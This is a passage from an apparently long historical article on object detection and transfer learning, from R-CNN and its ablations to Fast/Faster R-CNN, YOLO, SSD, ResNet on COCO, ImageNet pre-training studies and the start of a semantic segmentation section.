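The SVMs need negative examples, and it isn't obvious how to label a box that contains half a car. Girshick and colleagues counted a box as negative if its IoU with every car was below 0.3, and ignored the remaining boxes except the ground-truth ones. Raising the threshold to 0.5, as the Amsterdam group had done, reduced mAP by 5 points, and setting it to zero reduced it by 4. When fine-tuning the network, they also counted any proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5 as a positive example. This gave them about 30 times as many positive examples, which they thought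 necessary to keep a large network from memorising the training set.

Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates, and a regression step adjusts the boxes that remain. If a proposal has its centre at $P_x$ and width $P_w$, the corrected values are

$\hat{G}_x = P_w d_x + P_x$ and $\hat{G}_w = P_w \exp(d_w)$,

with matching formulas for the vertical position and the height. The corrections $d_x$ and $d_w$ are weighted sums of the network's last convolutional outputs. If $d_x$ is 0.1, the box moves right by a tenth of its own width, and if $d_w$ is 0.2, it becomes about 22% wider. Measuring the corrections relative to the box lets the same rule serve a distant car and a near one. The researchers added this step after an analysis of errors, in which R-CNN confused objects with the background or with other classes less often than a DPM did, but placed more of its boxes badly.

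### The scores, and where they came from

On the VOC 2010 test images, Girshick and colleagues report the following scores:

| Detector | Approach | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | HOG root and part filters | 33.4% |
| Amsterdam (UVA) | selective search, SIFT bag of words | 35.1% |
| Regionlets | selective search, hand-designed features | 39.7% |
| SegDPM | part model with segmentation cues | 40.4% |
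| R-CNN | selective search, network features | 53.7% |

The most informative comparison is with the Amsterdam detector, which used the same proposal method as R-CNN but described each box with SIFT instead of a convolutional network. R-CNN scored 18.6 points higher. Box regression, which the Amsterdam detector lacked, accounts for 3 to 4 of those points, leaving about 15.

Even those 15 points don't isolate the effect of the features, because R-CNN's network had also trained on ImageNet. The SVMs differed too, although this should have favoured Amsterdam's system, whose kernel allowed curved boundaries while R-CNN's allowed only flat ones. The comparison does rule out better proposals as the explanation for the gain.

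An ablation, which is an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time, gives more detail. These are scores on the VOC 2007 test images:

| System | mAP |
|---|---|
| DPM with HOG | 33.7% |
| DPM with HOG and sketch tokens | 29.1% |
| DPM with sparse codes | 34.3% |
| R-CNN, network trained on ImageNet only | 46.2% |
| R-CNN, fine-tuned on VOC | 54.2% |
| R-CNN, fine-tuned, with box regression | 58.5% |
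| The same with the 16-layer VGG network | 66.0% |

The network features were 12.5 points ahead of the DPM before the network was fine-tuned on VOC. Fine-tuning added 8.0 points and box regression added 4.3. Replacing the AlexNet-style network with VGG, a deeper network designed by Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford, added another 7.5, but VGG took about seven times as long to run.

Sketch tokens and sparse codes are also learned features. Sketch tokens come from a classifier trained to recognise 150 kinds of contour in small patches, and sparse codes describe each tiny patch as a mixture of 100 learned patterns. Both groups built on private versions of the DPM that scored lower than the public one, so the fair comparison is with their own baselines, which sketch tokens beat by 2.5 points and sparse codes by 4. Replacing a designed description of small patches with a learned one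 therefore helped only a little. The larger gain came with a deep network and a million labelled photographs, and this table can't show how much each contributed.

R-CNN's gain over the DPM also varied widely between classes. On dogs, fine-tuned R-CNN without box regression scored 56.1% against the DPM's 12.7%, and on birds 50.0% against 10.2%. On horses it scored 60.6% against 58.1%, and without fine-tuning it scored 52.5%, below the DPM. DPMs were already good at objects with a stable outline. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so some of the gain on dogs may come from pre-training on photographs of dogs.

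Girshick and colleagues checked whether the network could have memorised VOC test images that were also in ImageNet. Of the 4,952 VOC 2007 test images, they found 31 in both collections by comparing Flickr identifiers and 38 by searching for near-duplicates. For VOC 2012 the share was 1.5%. This overlap is too small to explain the gain. They had also made their design choices on VOC 2007 and submitted final results for the later years only once, so the gain can't have come from repeated attempts on the hidden test labels.

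### The first version was much less dramatic

The figures above come from the fifth version of the paper, from 2014. The version that Girshick and colleagues released in November 2013 had lower scores:

| Test images | Best engineered score | R-CNN, November 2013 | R-CNN, 2014, before VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 41.7% (Regionlets) | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| VOC 2010 | 40.4% (SegDPM) | 43.5% | 53.7% |
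| VOC 2012 | 40.9% (Amsterdam) | 43.2% | 53.3% |

The 40.9% is the average of the twenty class scores that Everingham and colleagues list for the winning entry in 2012. The first R-CNN scored 2.3 points higher. That would have been an ordinary yearly gain for the contest, smaller than the one in 2011. It was also smaller than the effect of choosing the wrong threshold for negative examples, which would have lowered R-CNN's score by 5 points.

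That margin understates what the network contributed, because the strongest engineered systems adjusted each box's score according to what else was in the picture, whereas R-CNN scored each box by itself. Without this rescoring, SegDPM's score on VOC 2010 falls from 40.4% to 36.6%. The first R-CNN led the single-system version of the Amsterdam detector by 8.4 points, and neither system used box regression. That lead is perhaps the cleanest estimate of how much network features, together with their ImageNet training, initially improved detection.

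Girshick and colleagues gained the next ten points within months, reporting 53.3% on VOC 2012 in the CVPR 2014 version of their paper. According to the paper's list of revisions, the improvement came from box regression, the border of surrounding pixels, and a learning rate ten times higher at the start of fine-tuning. None of these required a new kind of network, and DPMs had used a form of box regression for years.

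Retrospective charts tend to omit the 43% result from November 2013. One in lecture slides from the University of Washington continues the contest record with 53% for "R-CNN v1" and 62% for "R-CNN v2". Object detection did break with its trend, since the 12-point gain between the 2012 winner and the 2014 conference version was larger than the gain in any earlier contest year. But most of that gain came from learning how to use the network, and only a small part appeared in the first results.

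### Convolutional detectors that did worse

Other groups tried convolutional networks on detection at about the same time, with much less success. Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google treated finding an object as a regression problem. Their system, DetectorNet, ran a network at a coarse set of window positions to predict rough masks for the whole object and for its left, right, top and bottom parts, then grouped the masks into boxes. Girshick and colleagues cite its VOC 2007 score as 30.5%, three points below the DPM with HOG features.

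The OverFeat network, whose features Razavian and colleagues later reused, was also part of a detector. The detector classified windows at roughly 1,500 positions and used regression to predict the box of a nearby object. On the 200-class ImageNet detection task of 2013, it reached 24.3%, while R-CNN reached 31.4%. Most competing entries already used convolutional networks, and their results varied widely.

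Girshick and colleagues point out that OverFeat is roughly a special case of R-CNN. If R-CNN used a regular grid of square windows instead of selective search, and one box regressor for all classes instead of one per class, the two systems would be very similar apart from how they are trained. OverFeat was about nine times faster than R-CNN because it shared computation between overlapping windows.

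Training made a large difference on this task as well. With a network trained only on ImageNet classification and SVMs trained on a small set of detection examples, R-CNN scored 20.9% on held-out validation images. Training the SVMs on more examples raised this to 24.1%. Fine-tuning the network on the small set brought it to 26.5%, fine-tuning on the larger set to 29.7%, and box regression to 31.0%. Together these changes added 10.1 points without altering the network's design, which is more than the gap between R-CNN and OverFeat.

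Using a convolutional network was therefore not enough to beat the engineered detectors. On the same VOC 2007 photographs, a convolutional detector could score three points below a DPM or 25 points above it, depending on how its builders chose the windows, trained the network and corrected the boxes.

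## One jump or many steps? Object detection from 2014 to 2016

R-CNN kept selective search, SVMs and several separate training stages from older detectors. Over the next two years, researchers replaced these parts one at a time, and other groups supplied deeper networks. If progress was continuous, these later steps should account for a large share of the total gain.

### A part model with learned features

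In their 2014 report on deformable part models, Girshick and colleagues translated each step of the DPM's scoring into a network layer:

1. Sliding the root filter and the $P$ part filters over the features is a convolution. It gives $P + 1$ maps of responses.
2. Each part's search for its best position is a pooling layer, with the learned deformation cost in place of a fixed window.
3. Adding up the root and its parts is a second convolution. Its filter contains a single 1 for each map, at that part's anchor, and zeros everywhere else.
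4. Taking the highest-scoring component, such as the side view of a car, is a maximum over several such networks. Neural network researchers had recently introduced the same operation as "maxout".

Once the DPM is a network, one can feed it the output of another network. DeepPyramid DPM does this by replacing HOG with the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet-style network trained on ImageNet. Girshick and colleagues didn't fine-tune that network for detection. They trained the DPM on top of it with the usual latent SVM, and tested it with and without parts on VOC 2007:

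| Features | No parts | Eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| Fifth network layer | 43.3% | 44.4% |

Parts added 8.5 points to the HOG detector but only 1.1 to the one with learned features, probably because some filters in the fifth layer already respond to parts, such as a cat's head or a person's face. The researchers then removed the explicit parts and let each filter's response spread to neighbouring positions, which raised the score to 45.2%. That was a point higher than R-CNN using features from the same layer, when neither was fine-tuned.

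The DPM is formally a convolutional network, but its central idea contributed little once the features were learned, which fits poorly with the continuous account. Learned features explain only part of DeepPyramid DPM's 11.5-point gain over the HOG detector. DeepPyramid DPM also trained on badly placed boxes as negative examples, which was not standard for DPMs. Without them it scored 38.8%, only 5.1 points above the HOG version.

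### Computing features once per image

R-CNN ran its network separately on about 2,000 overlapping crops, so it processed the same pixels over and over. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) introduced SPPnet, which avoids this repetition by running the convolutional layers once over the whole image and then cutting each candidate box out of the resulting feature map.

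SPPnet divides each box into grids of 1×1, 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 cells and keeps each filter's largest response in each cell. With 50 cells and 256 filters, this gives 12,800 numbers for any box, so SPPnet doesn't need to warp boxes to a fixed size. The method applies the spatial pyramid from bag-of-words systems to network outputs instead of visual words.

R-CNN processed about 103 million pixels per image, in 2,000 crops of 227 by 227. A whole image whose shorter side is 688 pixels contains about 0.6 million, some 160 times fewer. The best version of SPPnet processed each image at five sizes, which reduced its advantage. With the same pre-trained network, it matched R-CNN's 59.2% on VOC 2007 and cut the time per image from 14.5 seconds to 0.38, excluding the one or two seconds for selective search.

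### One loss instead of three stages

Training SPPnet still took three stages, which were fine-tuning the fully connected layers, fitting SVMs, and then fitting box regressors. This process never adjusted the convolutional layers for detection. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) merged the three stages into one.

Fast R-CNN simplifies SPPnet's pyramid to a single grid, which Girshick calls region-of-interest pooling. With a 7×7 grid, a box that covers 14 by 21 cells of the feature map becomes 49 smaller windows of 2 by 3 cells, and each filter keeps its largest response in each window. Two output layers follow. One gives a probability for every class, including background, and the other gives corrections to the box for each object class. Training minimises their combined error,

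$L = -\log p_u + [u \geq 1] \sum_{i} \text{smooth}_{L_1}(t_i^u - v_i)$,

where $u$ is the true class, $p_u$ is the probability that the network gives it, $t_i^u$ are the four predicted corrections for that class and $v_i$ are the right ones. The bracket equals 1 for objects and 0 for background, which has no true box. The function $\text{smooth}_{L_1}(x)$ is $0.5x^2$ for errors below 1 and $|x| - 0.5$ for larger ones. An error of 3 thus costs 2.5 instead of 4.5, so a few very bad boxes can't dominate the training.

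Gradients from both terms flow back into the convolutional layers. Earlier training methods had made this very slow because each batch drew its boxes from many images. Girshick took 64 boxes from each of two images, so boxes from the same image could share most of the computation.

He then compared Fast R-CNN with R-CNN on VOC 2007, using three pre-trained networks. The times are in seconds per image on a graphics card and exclude the time taken to generate proposals.

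| Network | R-CNN mAP | Fast R-CNN mAP | R-CNN time | Fast R-CNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-style | 58.5% | 57.1% | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Same depth, wider | 60.2% | 59.2% | 12.1 | 0.15 |
| VGG, 16 layers | 66.0% | 66.9% | 47.0 | 0.32 |

Fast R-CNN, the more unified system, was about a point less accurate on the two smaller networks but slightly better on VGG. An ablation suggests that it did better on VGG because training adapted the convolutional layers to detection. With those layers frozen, it scored 61.4%, which was 5.5 points lower. Training the box corrections separately, after the classifier, gave 64.0% instead of 66.9%. The SVMs were unnecessary, since putting them back lowered the score by 0.1 points.

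Selective search was harder to replace. When Girshick swapped its proposals for about 45,000 regularly spaced boxes per image, the wider network's score fell to 52.9%. The hand-designed proposals therefore improved accuracy as well as speed, presumably by removing many confusing boxes before classification.

### Learning where to look

Fast R-CNN with VGG needed 1.8 seconds per image, and selective search took about 1.5 of them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced selective search with a small network that uses the feature map the detector has already computed.

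This region proposal network slides a 3×3 window over the map. At each position it uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor it predicts a score for containing any object and four corrections that fit the anchor to the object more closely. A map of 60 by 40 positions has about 20,000 anchors. During training, an anchor counts as positive if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7 and as negative if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. At test time the system removes near-duplicates and passes the best 300 boxes to Fast R-CNN.

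Proposals now took 10 milliseconds, and the whole detector took 198. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the speed comparison with selective search is somewhat unfair, because selective search ran on an ordinary processor and their network ran on a graphics card. The VOC 2007 score rose from 66.9% to 69.9%. The selective search version scored 68.1% when run with their own code, so the learned proposals may account for only 1.8 points of the 3-point gain.

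Much larger changes in individual classes partly cancelled each other out. Bottles rose from 36.6% to 49.9%, chairs from 40.7% to 52.2% and people from 69.0% to 76.3%, while aeroplanes fell from 74.5% to 70.0%. DeepPyramid DPM, which used sliding windows, had scored higher than the comparable R-CNN on the same three classes and lower on aeroplanes. Selective search evidently had trouble isolating bottles, chairs and people by merging segments of similar colour.

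Faster R-CNN still classified its boxes in a second stage. YOLO, which Joseph Redmon and colleagues released in 2015, predicts classes and boxes together in a single pass. It divides the image into a 7×7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities. Its standard version scored 63.4% on VOC 2007 at 45 images per second. With so few boxes, it detected groups of small objects poorly. SSD, from Wei Liu and colleagues, followed later that year. It predicts classes directly for anchor-like boxes on several feature maps, using the finer maps for small objects and the coarser ones for large ones. Without a separate proposal stage, it reached 74.3% at 59 images per second, while Faster R-CNN with VGG scored 73.2% with the same VOC training images.

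### COCO and deeper networks

Detectors were now doing well enough on VOC that researchers wanted a harder test. In 2014, Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context), which has 80 object classes in cluttered everyday scenes. Their DPM baseline, trained on COCO images, reached a mean average precision of about 19% on the twenty classes COCO shares with VOC, using VOC's overlap threshold of 0.5. Girshick later obtained 35.9% with Fast R-CNN on all 80 classes at the same threshold.

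COCO's main score is stricter. It is the average of mAP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If an image contains one dog and a detector's only box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.72, the box counts as correct at the first five thresholds and wrong at the other five. The detector would score 100% on VOC's measure and 50% on COCO's. Fast R-CNN scored only 19.7% on COCO's measure.

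The next large gain came from a better backbone, the pre-trained network that computes a detector's features. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network increased errors even on the training images, so overfitting couldn't be the cause. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), by He and his colleagues at Microsoft Research, introduced ResNet, which adds the input of each small group of layers to that group's output. The group then computes $F(x) + x$ instead of $F(x)$. If the extra layers aren't useful, training only has to push $F(x)$ towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy $x$ through several layers.

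Replacing VGG with a 101-layer ResNet in Faster R-CNN, while leaving the detection method otherwise the same, raised the COCO score on validation images from 21.2% to 27.2%. The score at the 0.5 threshold alone rose from 41.5% to 48.4%. The gain at the strict thresholds was larger than one would expect if the new network had only become better at naming objects, so it probably placed boxes more accurately too.

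Their entry won the 2015 COCO contest with 37.4%. More than half of the gain over the VGG version came from steps other than the new backbone. Re-examining each corrected box added 2.7 points and testing at several image sizes added 2.5, while context from the whole image added only 0.1. With validation images included in training, a single model scored 34.9% on the test server, and combining three networks added the last 2.5 points. In 2016 a Google team won with about 41%, a much smaller advance. Its entry was an ensemble of five Faster R-CNN detectors, the same basic detector used in the 2015 entry.

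*Recent Advances in Object Detection in the Age of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes COCO as the field's de facto standard and VOC as starting to become outdated. Later systems also replaced anchors and non-maximum suppression, and many now use transformers, a network design from language processing. One of these, Co-DETR, reached 66.0% on COCO in 2023 and was still among the best published detectors in 2025. Older designs remain in use, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) calls Faster R-CNN a leading choice for applications that need high accuracy, such as medical imaging.

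### Adding up the steps

VOC 2007 allows the most complete accounting of what followed R-CNN. Each row below changes one thing from the row before.

| Detector | mAP | Gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN, AlexNet-style network | 58.5% | – | – |
| R-CNN, VGG | 66.0% | 7.5 | backbone |
| Fast R-CNN, VGG | 66.9% | 0.9 | detection design |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 69.9% | 3.0 | detection design |
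| The same, with VOC 2012 training images | 73.2% | 3.3 | data |
| The same, with ResNet-101 | 76.4% | 3.2 | backbone |

These steps add 17.9 points. That is about as much as the 2014 version of R-CNN had gained over Regionlets, the best engineered detector (16.8 points), and somewhat less than it had gained over the DPM (24.8 points). The later steps look larger relative to the room left for improvement. R-CNN closed 29% of the gap between Regionlets and a perfect score, and the later steps closed 43% of the gap that remained.

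Better backbones accounted for 10.7 of the 17.9 points, and better detection design for 3.9. This split depends on the order in which the changes are counted, because Fast R-CNN would have lowered accuracy on the AlexNet-style network. Even so, most of the later gain in accuracy came from networks first built to classify ImageNet photographs. Detection researchers could download VGG and use it directly in R-CNN.

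Better design mattered far more for speed than for accuracy. The time to process an image fell from almost 50 seconds for R-CNN with VGG to 0.2 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Training the VGG detector took 84 hours in R-CNN and 9.5 hours in Fast R-CNN. Researchers could therefore run many more experiments, and some of the later accuracy gains probably depended on them.

Object detection appears to have improved in several steps rather than one jump, but faster than before. On VOC 2012, the first R-CNN scored 43.2% in November 2013 and the best ResNet entry scored 83.8% in November 2015, an average gain of about 20 points a year. The largest gain in any year of the original contest had been 9 points. The 2014 revision of R-CNN and the ResNet entry's lead over the previous best were two of the steps, each about 10 points. Some of the ResNet entry's lead came from extra data rather than a better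 network, since adding COCO's training images had already raised Faster R-CNN with VGG from 70.4% to 75.9%.

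## Were the gains due to features learned on ImageNet?

Every detector from R-CNN to Faster R-CNN started as a network trained to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. This training might not help with other tasks, because the network might tell those classes apart using cues that are useless for recognising a kitchen or a species of flower. Even if the features are general, the same network might have done as well if trained only on the target task.

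### What the layers respond to

The first layer of a network trained on photographs hardly depends on the task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) note in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that it nearly always contains filters for oriented edges and blobs of colour, even when the training uses no labels. Researchers who get anything else suspect a bug. Each output of the last layer belongs to a single class, such as Yorkshire terriers, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

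In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) compared features from different layers of their own copy of AlexNet. They plotted the features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. Features from the first pooling layer showed no clear grouping by subject. Features from the sixth layer, the first fully connected one, separated indoor from outdoor pictures, although the training labels only named objects. The same grouping appeared on SUN-397, a collection of scene photographs not used in training.

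Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, found that a network can also learn finer distinctions than its training labels require. They merged ImageNet's classes into 127 broad ones and trained a network on only those. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbour, measured by the network's outputs, belonged to the same narrow class, such as whether a macaque's neighbour was another macaque rather than some other monkey. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the narrow classes.

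The most useful features for a new task tend to come from late in the network, but not from the end. When Razavian and colleagues trained a linear SVM on features from each layer of OverFeat, accuracy on VOC 2007 rose with depth until the last two fully connected layers. Donahue and colleagues found a similar pattern on Caltech-101, where an SVM reached 77.1% with features from the fifth layer, 84.8% with the sixth and 83.2% with the seventh.

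### A linear classifier in place of a pipeline

A linear classifier on 4,096 off-the-shelf features needs only 4,096 weights and a constant for each class, so a few dozen labelled examples may be enough to train it.

Donahue and colleagues reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101 with 30 training images per class, using an SVM with dropout on the sixth layer's outputs. The best engineered system they cite, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature through a learned mixture of kernels, had reached 84.3%. Their lead on SUN-397 was also small, at 40.9% against 38.0%. With only one training image per class on Caltech-101, Donahue and colleagues' system still reached 33.0%.

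The lead was much larger when the training and test photographs came from different sources. In one benchmark, classifiers are trained on Amazon's product pictures of office objects and tested on webcam images of them. An SVM got 11% right with SURF, an engineered descriptor of local patches, and 52% with the network features. Methods that adapt a classifier to the new source, which also used a few labelled webcam images, raised both scores but left a gap of 35 to 42 points.

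The table shows Razavian and colleagues' results on scenes, birds and three further tasks. The scores are mean average precision for VOC and for the attributes of people, such as wearing a hat, and mean accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Best engineered system | Extra information it used | Network features, plain | Network features, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 objects | 71.1% | images from outside VOC | 73.9% | 77.2% |
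| MIT indoor scenes | 64.0% | – | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| Caltech-UCSD birds | 56.8% | labels for bird parts | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Oxford flowers | 80.7% | flower outlines | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Attributes of people | 69.9% | labels for body parts | 70.8% | 73.0% |

The augmented version computes features for 16 variants of each image: the original, five crops and two rotations, and the mirror image of each. At test time it sums the classifier's responses to the variants. Augmentation isn't specific to neural networks, so the plain version is a fairer measure of the features alone. The engineered systems still beat the plain version on scenes, birds and flowers.

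Two of those three defeats look less clear after allowing for the extra information the engineered systems used. Without flower outlines, the best engineered system scored 76.7%, which reduces its lead over the plain features from 6.0 points to 2.0. On birds, the only listed engineered system that didn't use part labels scored 17.3%, although it was a simple baseline and better ones were probably possible. Donahue and colleagues also reached 58.8% on birds with a plain classifier on their own network's features, two points above the best engineered system, so the result depended on details of the network and the classifier. On indoor scenes, the winning system didn't use extra information of this kind, but it took weeks to select and train its part detectors.

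The birds also allow a more controlled comparison. An existing system located each bird's parts with a deformable part model, described them with hand-designed features and scored 51.0%. Donahue and colleagues kept its part predictions and pooling weights but replaced its features with the network's. This hybrid, described earlier, scored 65.0%. The 14-point gain is close to R-CNN's lead of about 15 points over the Amsterdam detector, which used the same region proposals. In both cases, switching to the network's features also added over a million labelled images to the training data.

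In a footnote, Donahue and colleagues report that features from the same network with random weights, and so without any training on ImageNet, did about as well on Caltech-101 as traditional hand-designed features. On that dataset, the architecture alone therefore matched the older features but did not beat them.

### Copying a network layer by layer

Yosinski and colleagues measured how general each layer is. They split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A into a new network, froze them, initialized the remaining layers randomly and trained those on B. If the new network is as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers are as useful for B as for A.

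Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy. Copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. This was partly because later layers are specialised for the classes in A, but a control experiment revealed a second cause. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network B, froze them and retrained the rest on B again. The task hadn't changed, so specialisation couldn't reduce accuracy, yet accuracy still fell when they copied three to six layers, and most of all with four or five. Neighbouring layers had apparently adjusted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that adjustment. They call this "fragile co-adaptation". It accounts for most of the loss in the middle of the network, while specialisation accounts for most of it at layers six and seven.

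This may explain why off-the-shelf features from the sixth or seventh layer worked so well. Cutting the network there keeps together the middle layers, which depend on each other, and the features' remaining specialisation lowers accuracy only a little if the new task resembles the old one. When the most layers were copied, accuracy fell by about 8 points between random halves of ImageNet, but by about 25 when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones.

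Letting the copied layers continue to learn removed the loss and produced a small gain. Fine-tuned networks did better than networks trained only on B, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 if they started with at least five copied layers. The extra training time can't explain this, because networks copied from B and trained for just as long didn't improve in the same way. Pre-training helped even though B already had hundreds of thousands of images.

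Copying more layers is not always better. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) describes later experiments with deeper networks and less similar datasets. In some of them, resetting several upper layers to random weights gave better results than copying everything except the final classifier.

### How much of ImageNet was needed?

After R-CNN, many researchers assumed that good general features required all of ImageNet. Huh and colleagues tested this by pre-training AlexNet on different parts of ImageNet and then fine-tuning it for detection on VOC 2007. The last column gives each result as a share of the 17-point gain from full pre-training.

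| Pre-training data | mAP | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes | 58.3% | 100% |
| 771 classes, none of them in VOC | 57.8% | 97% |
| 500 classes, half the images | 57.1% | 93% |
| All images, but 127 broad classes | 55.5% | 84% |
| 250 classes, a quarter of the images | 54.8% | 79% |
| Places, a collection of scene photographs | 53.8% | 74% |
| 125 classes, an eighth of the images | 50.6% | 55% |
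| None | 41.3% | 0% |

The shares are approximate because the figure for no pre-training comes from another paper. Even so, pre-training clearly mattered far more than the exact size of the dataset. An eighth of ImageNet provided more than half of the benefit, and the second half of the images added only about a point.

R-CNN's large gain on dogs might have come from ImageNet's many dog breeds. The second row shows the result of removing every ImageNet class that overlaps with VOC, which lowered the average score by only half a point. *Learning and Transferring Mid-Level Image Representations using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Oquab, Bottou and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion on VOC 2012 classification. Replacing the contest's usual 1,000 classes with 1,000 chosen at random from the 22,000 in the full ImageNet collection lowered the score slightly, though the random selection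 also had about a quarter fewer images. Adding 512 classes that resemble VOC's, such as hoofed mammals and furniture, to the usual 1,000 raised the score. Overlap therefore helps a little, but most of the gain from ImageNet didn't depend on the network having already learned the classes in the test.

Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet and point out that deeper networks might make better use of the remaining images. VOC may also be too similar to ImageNet to be a demanding test of generality.

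### Training without ImageNet

Oquab and colleagues tested directly whether the network needed ImageNet. They froze seven layers of a pre-trained network, added two new layers, and trained the new layers on about 500 patches from each VOC image. On VOC 2012 classification, this system scored about 4 points below the contest's winner. An identical network trained only on VOC scored nearly 8 points lower than the pre-trained one. Without ImageNet, AlexNet's design would not have displaced the engineered classifiers on this benchmark.

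DetectorNet, the Google detection system that scored three points below the DPM on VOC 2007, was not pre-trained. It also located objects differently from R-CNN, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause of its lower score, but the 17-point gap Huh and colleagues found suggests that the lack of ImageNet features was a large part of it.

A large network can fail on a small dataset by memorising the examples or by never starting to learn. Yosinski and colleagues saw the second problem when they trained AlexNet on reduced versions of ImageNet. With 250 images for each of the 1,000 classes it reached 38.4% accuracy, but with 100 per class it stayed at chance. Such a failure may be due more to the training settings than to the amount of data. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik trained a large network from scratch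 with "a surprisingly modest amount of data", although pre-training still improved its performance significantly.

Four years later, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) returned to the question in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They trained detectors on COCO from random weights and compared them with pre-trained versions of the same design. Their only changes were to train for longer and to use normalisation methods (which keep each layer's outputs in a steady range) suited to the small batches typical of detection.

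A detector trained from scratch needed longer training to match a pre-trained one. After 180,000 training steps, a Mask R-CNN detector with a 50-layer ResNet scored 36.8% from scratch and 40.3% with pre-training. After 540,000 steps, it scored 41.3% from scratch and 41.1% with pre-training. Pre-training had mainly saved time, but researchers who stopped at the usual point would have concluded that it improved accuracy by 3.5 points.

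He and colleagues then reduced the number of training images:

| Training images | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 118,000 | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| COCO, 35,000 | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| COCO, 10,000 | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| COCO, 3,500 | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| COCO, 1,000 | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| VOC, 15,000 | 77.6% | 82.7% |

The training settings for the smaller COCO sets were chosen to suit the pre-trained detector, which makes it more impressive that the detector trained from scratch tied with it at 35,000 and 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch scored only 5.4%, even after separate tuning. It fitted its training images just as well as the pre-trained one, so its low score was due to memorisation.

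VOC's 15,000 images were not enough for training from scratch, though 10,000 COCO images were, and the number of labelled objects may explain why. A VOC image contains 2.3 labelled objects on average, while a COCO image contains about seven. The VOC set therefore has around 35,000 labelled objects, as many as 5,000 COCO images. That is between the 3,500 COCO images at which training from scratch failed and the 10,000 at which it succeeded. VOC also has fewer classes, which may also have made training from scratch harder.

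Pre-training was therefore necessary for the results on VOC, including those that made R-CNN well known, and probably for any detection dataset of that size, but it was not necessary on COCO. The finding on COCO doesn't seem to depend on ResNet. He and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN there with VGG, a network from 2014, without any normalisation layers, and reached 35.2% from scratch, against 35.6% with pre-training. Researchers could in principle have built a detector like this soon after COCO appeared, but it would have been a strange thing to try, since the run from scratch took about a million training steps and looked like a failure for much of that time.

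The ImageNet features also had a weakness, because they came from a task that rewards naming an object but not locating it. When He and colleagues required an IoU of 0.75, detectors trained from scratch scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than the pre-trained ones. *Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (2019) reports that the two kinds of detector behave differently even at similar accuracy. He and colleagues cite a gain of only about 1.5 points on COCO from pre-training on a collection 3,000 times the size of ImageNet.

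"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" describes ImageNet pre-training as "a historical workaround" for a shortage of labelled data or computing power on the task itself. Training from scratch needed roughly as much computation as pre-training and fine-tuning together, so pre-training did not reduce the total. But one group could pre-train a network once and publish the weights, which saved other researchers from running the full training in every experiment.

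## Semantic segmentation: how much of the old pipeline survived?

A network trained on ImageNet learns to give the same answer wherever a dog appears in an image. This helps with naming the dog, but semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it also requires finding where the dog ends. By 2012 researchers had built tools for finding these boundaries, including methods for proposing regions and probabilistic models of how neighbouring labels fit together.

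### What the score rewards

VOC's segmentation task has 21 classes, twenty for objects and one for background. Each class's score is its number of correct pixels divided by the total of its correct pixels, false alarms and misses, and mean IU is the average of these scores. Suppose a test set has 80 background pixels and 20 dog pixels, and a system labels 10 of the dog pixels as background and 5 of the background pixels as dog. Its score is 10/(10 + 5 + 10) = 40% for dogs and 75/(75 + 10 + 5) = 83% for background. The mean IU is 62%, although 85% of the labels are right. Calling everything background would get 80% of the labels right but a mean IU of only 40%.

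The score is surprisingly insensitive to outlines. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) shrank the correct labels for VOC images and enlarged them again, to see how well a system could score if it recognised everything but worked on a coarse grid. The labels scored 86.1% after shrinking by a factor of 32, and 96.4% after shrinking by a factor of 8. The best systems of the time scored around 50%, so most of their errors must have come from failing to recognise objects.

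### Label regions first, pixels later

The leading engineered system was O2P, short for second-order pooling, which João Carreira and colleagues published in 2012. It labelled an image in four steps:

1. A proposal method called CPMC produces about 150 candidate regions.
2. O2P computes variants of SIFT and another hand-designed descriptor throughout each region and pools them into one description.
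3. For every class, a regression version of the SVM predicts how good the region is as an outline of such an object.
4. The system pastes the best regions onto the image, and their pixels take their labels.

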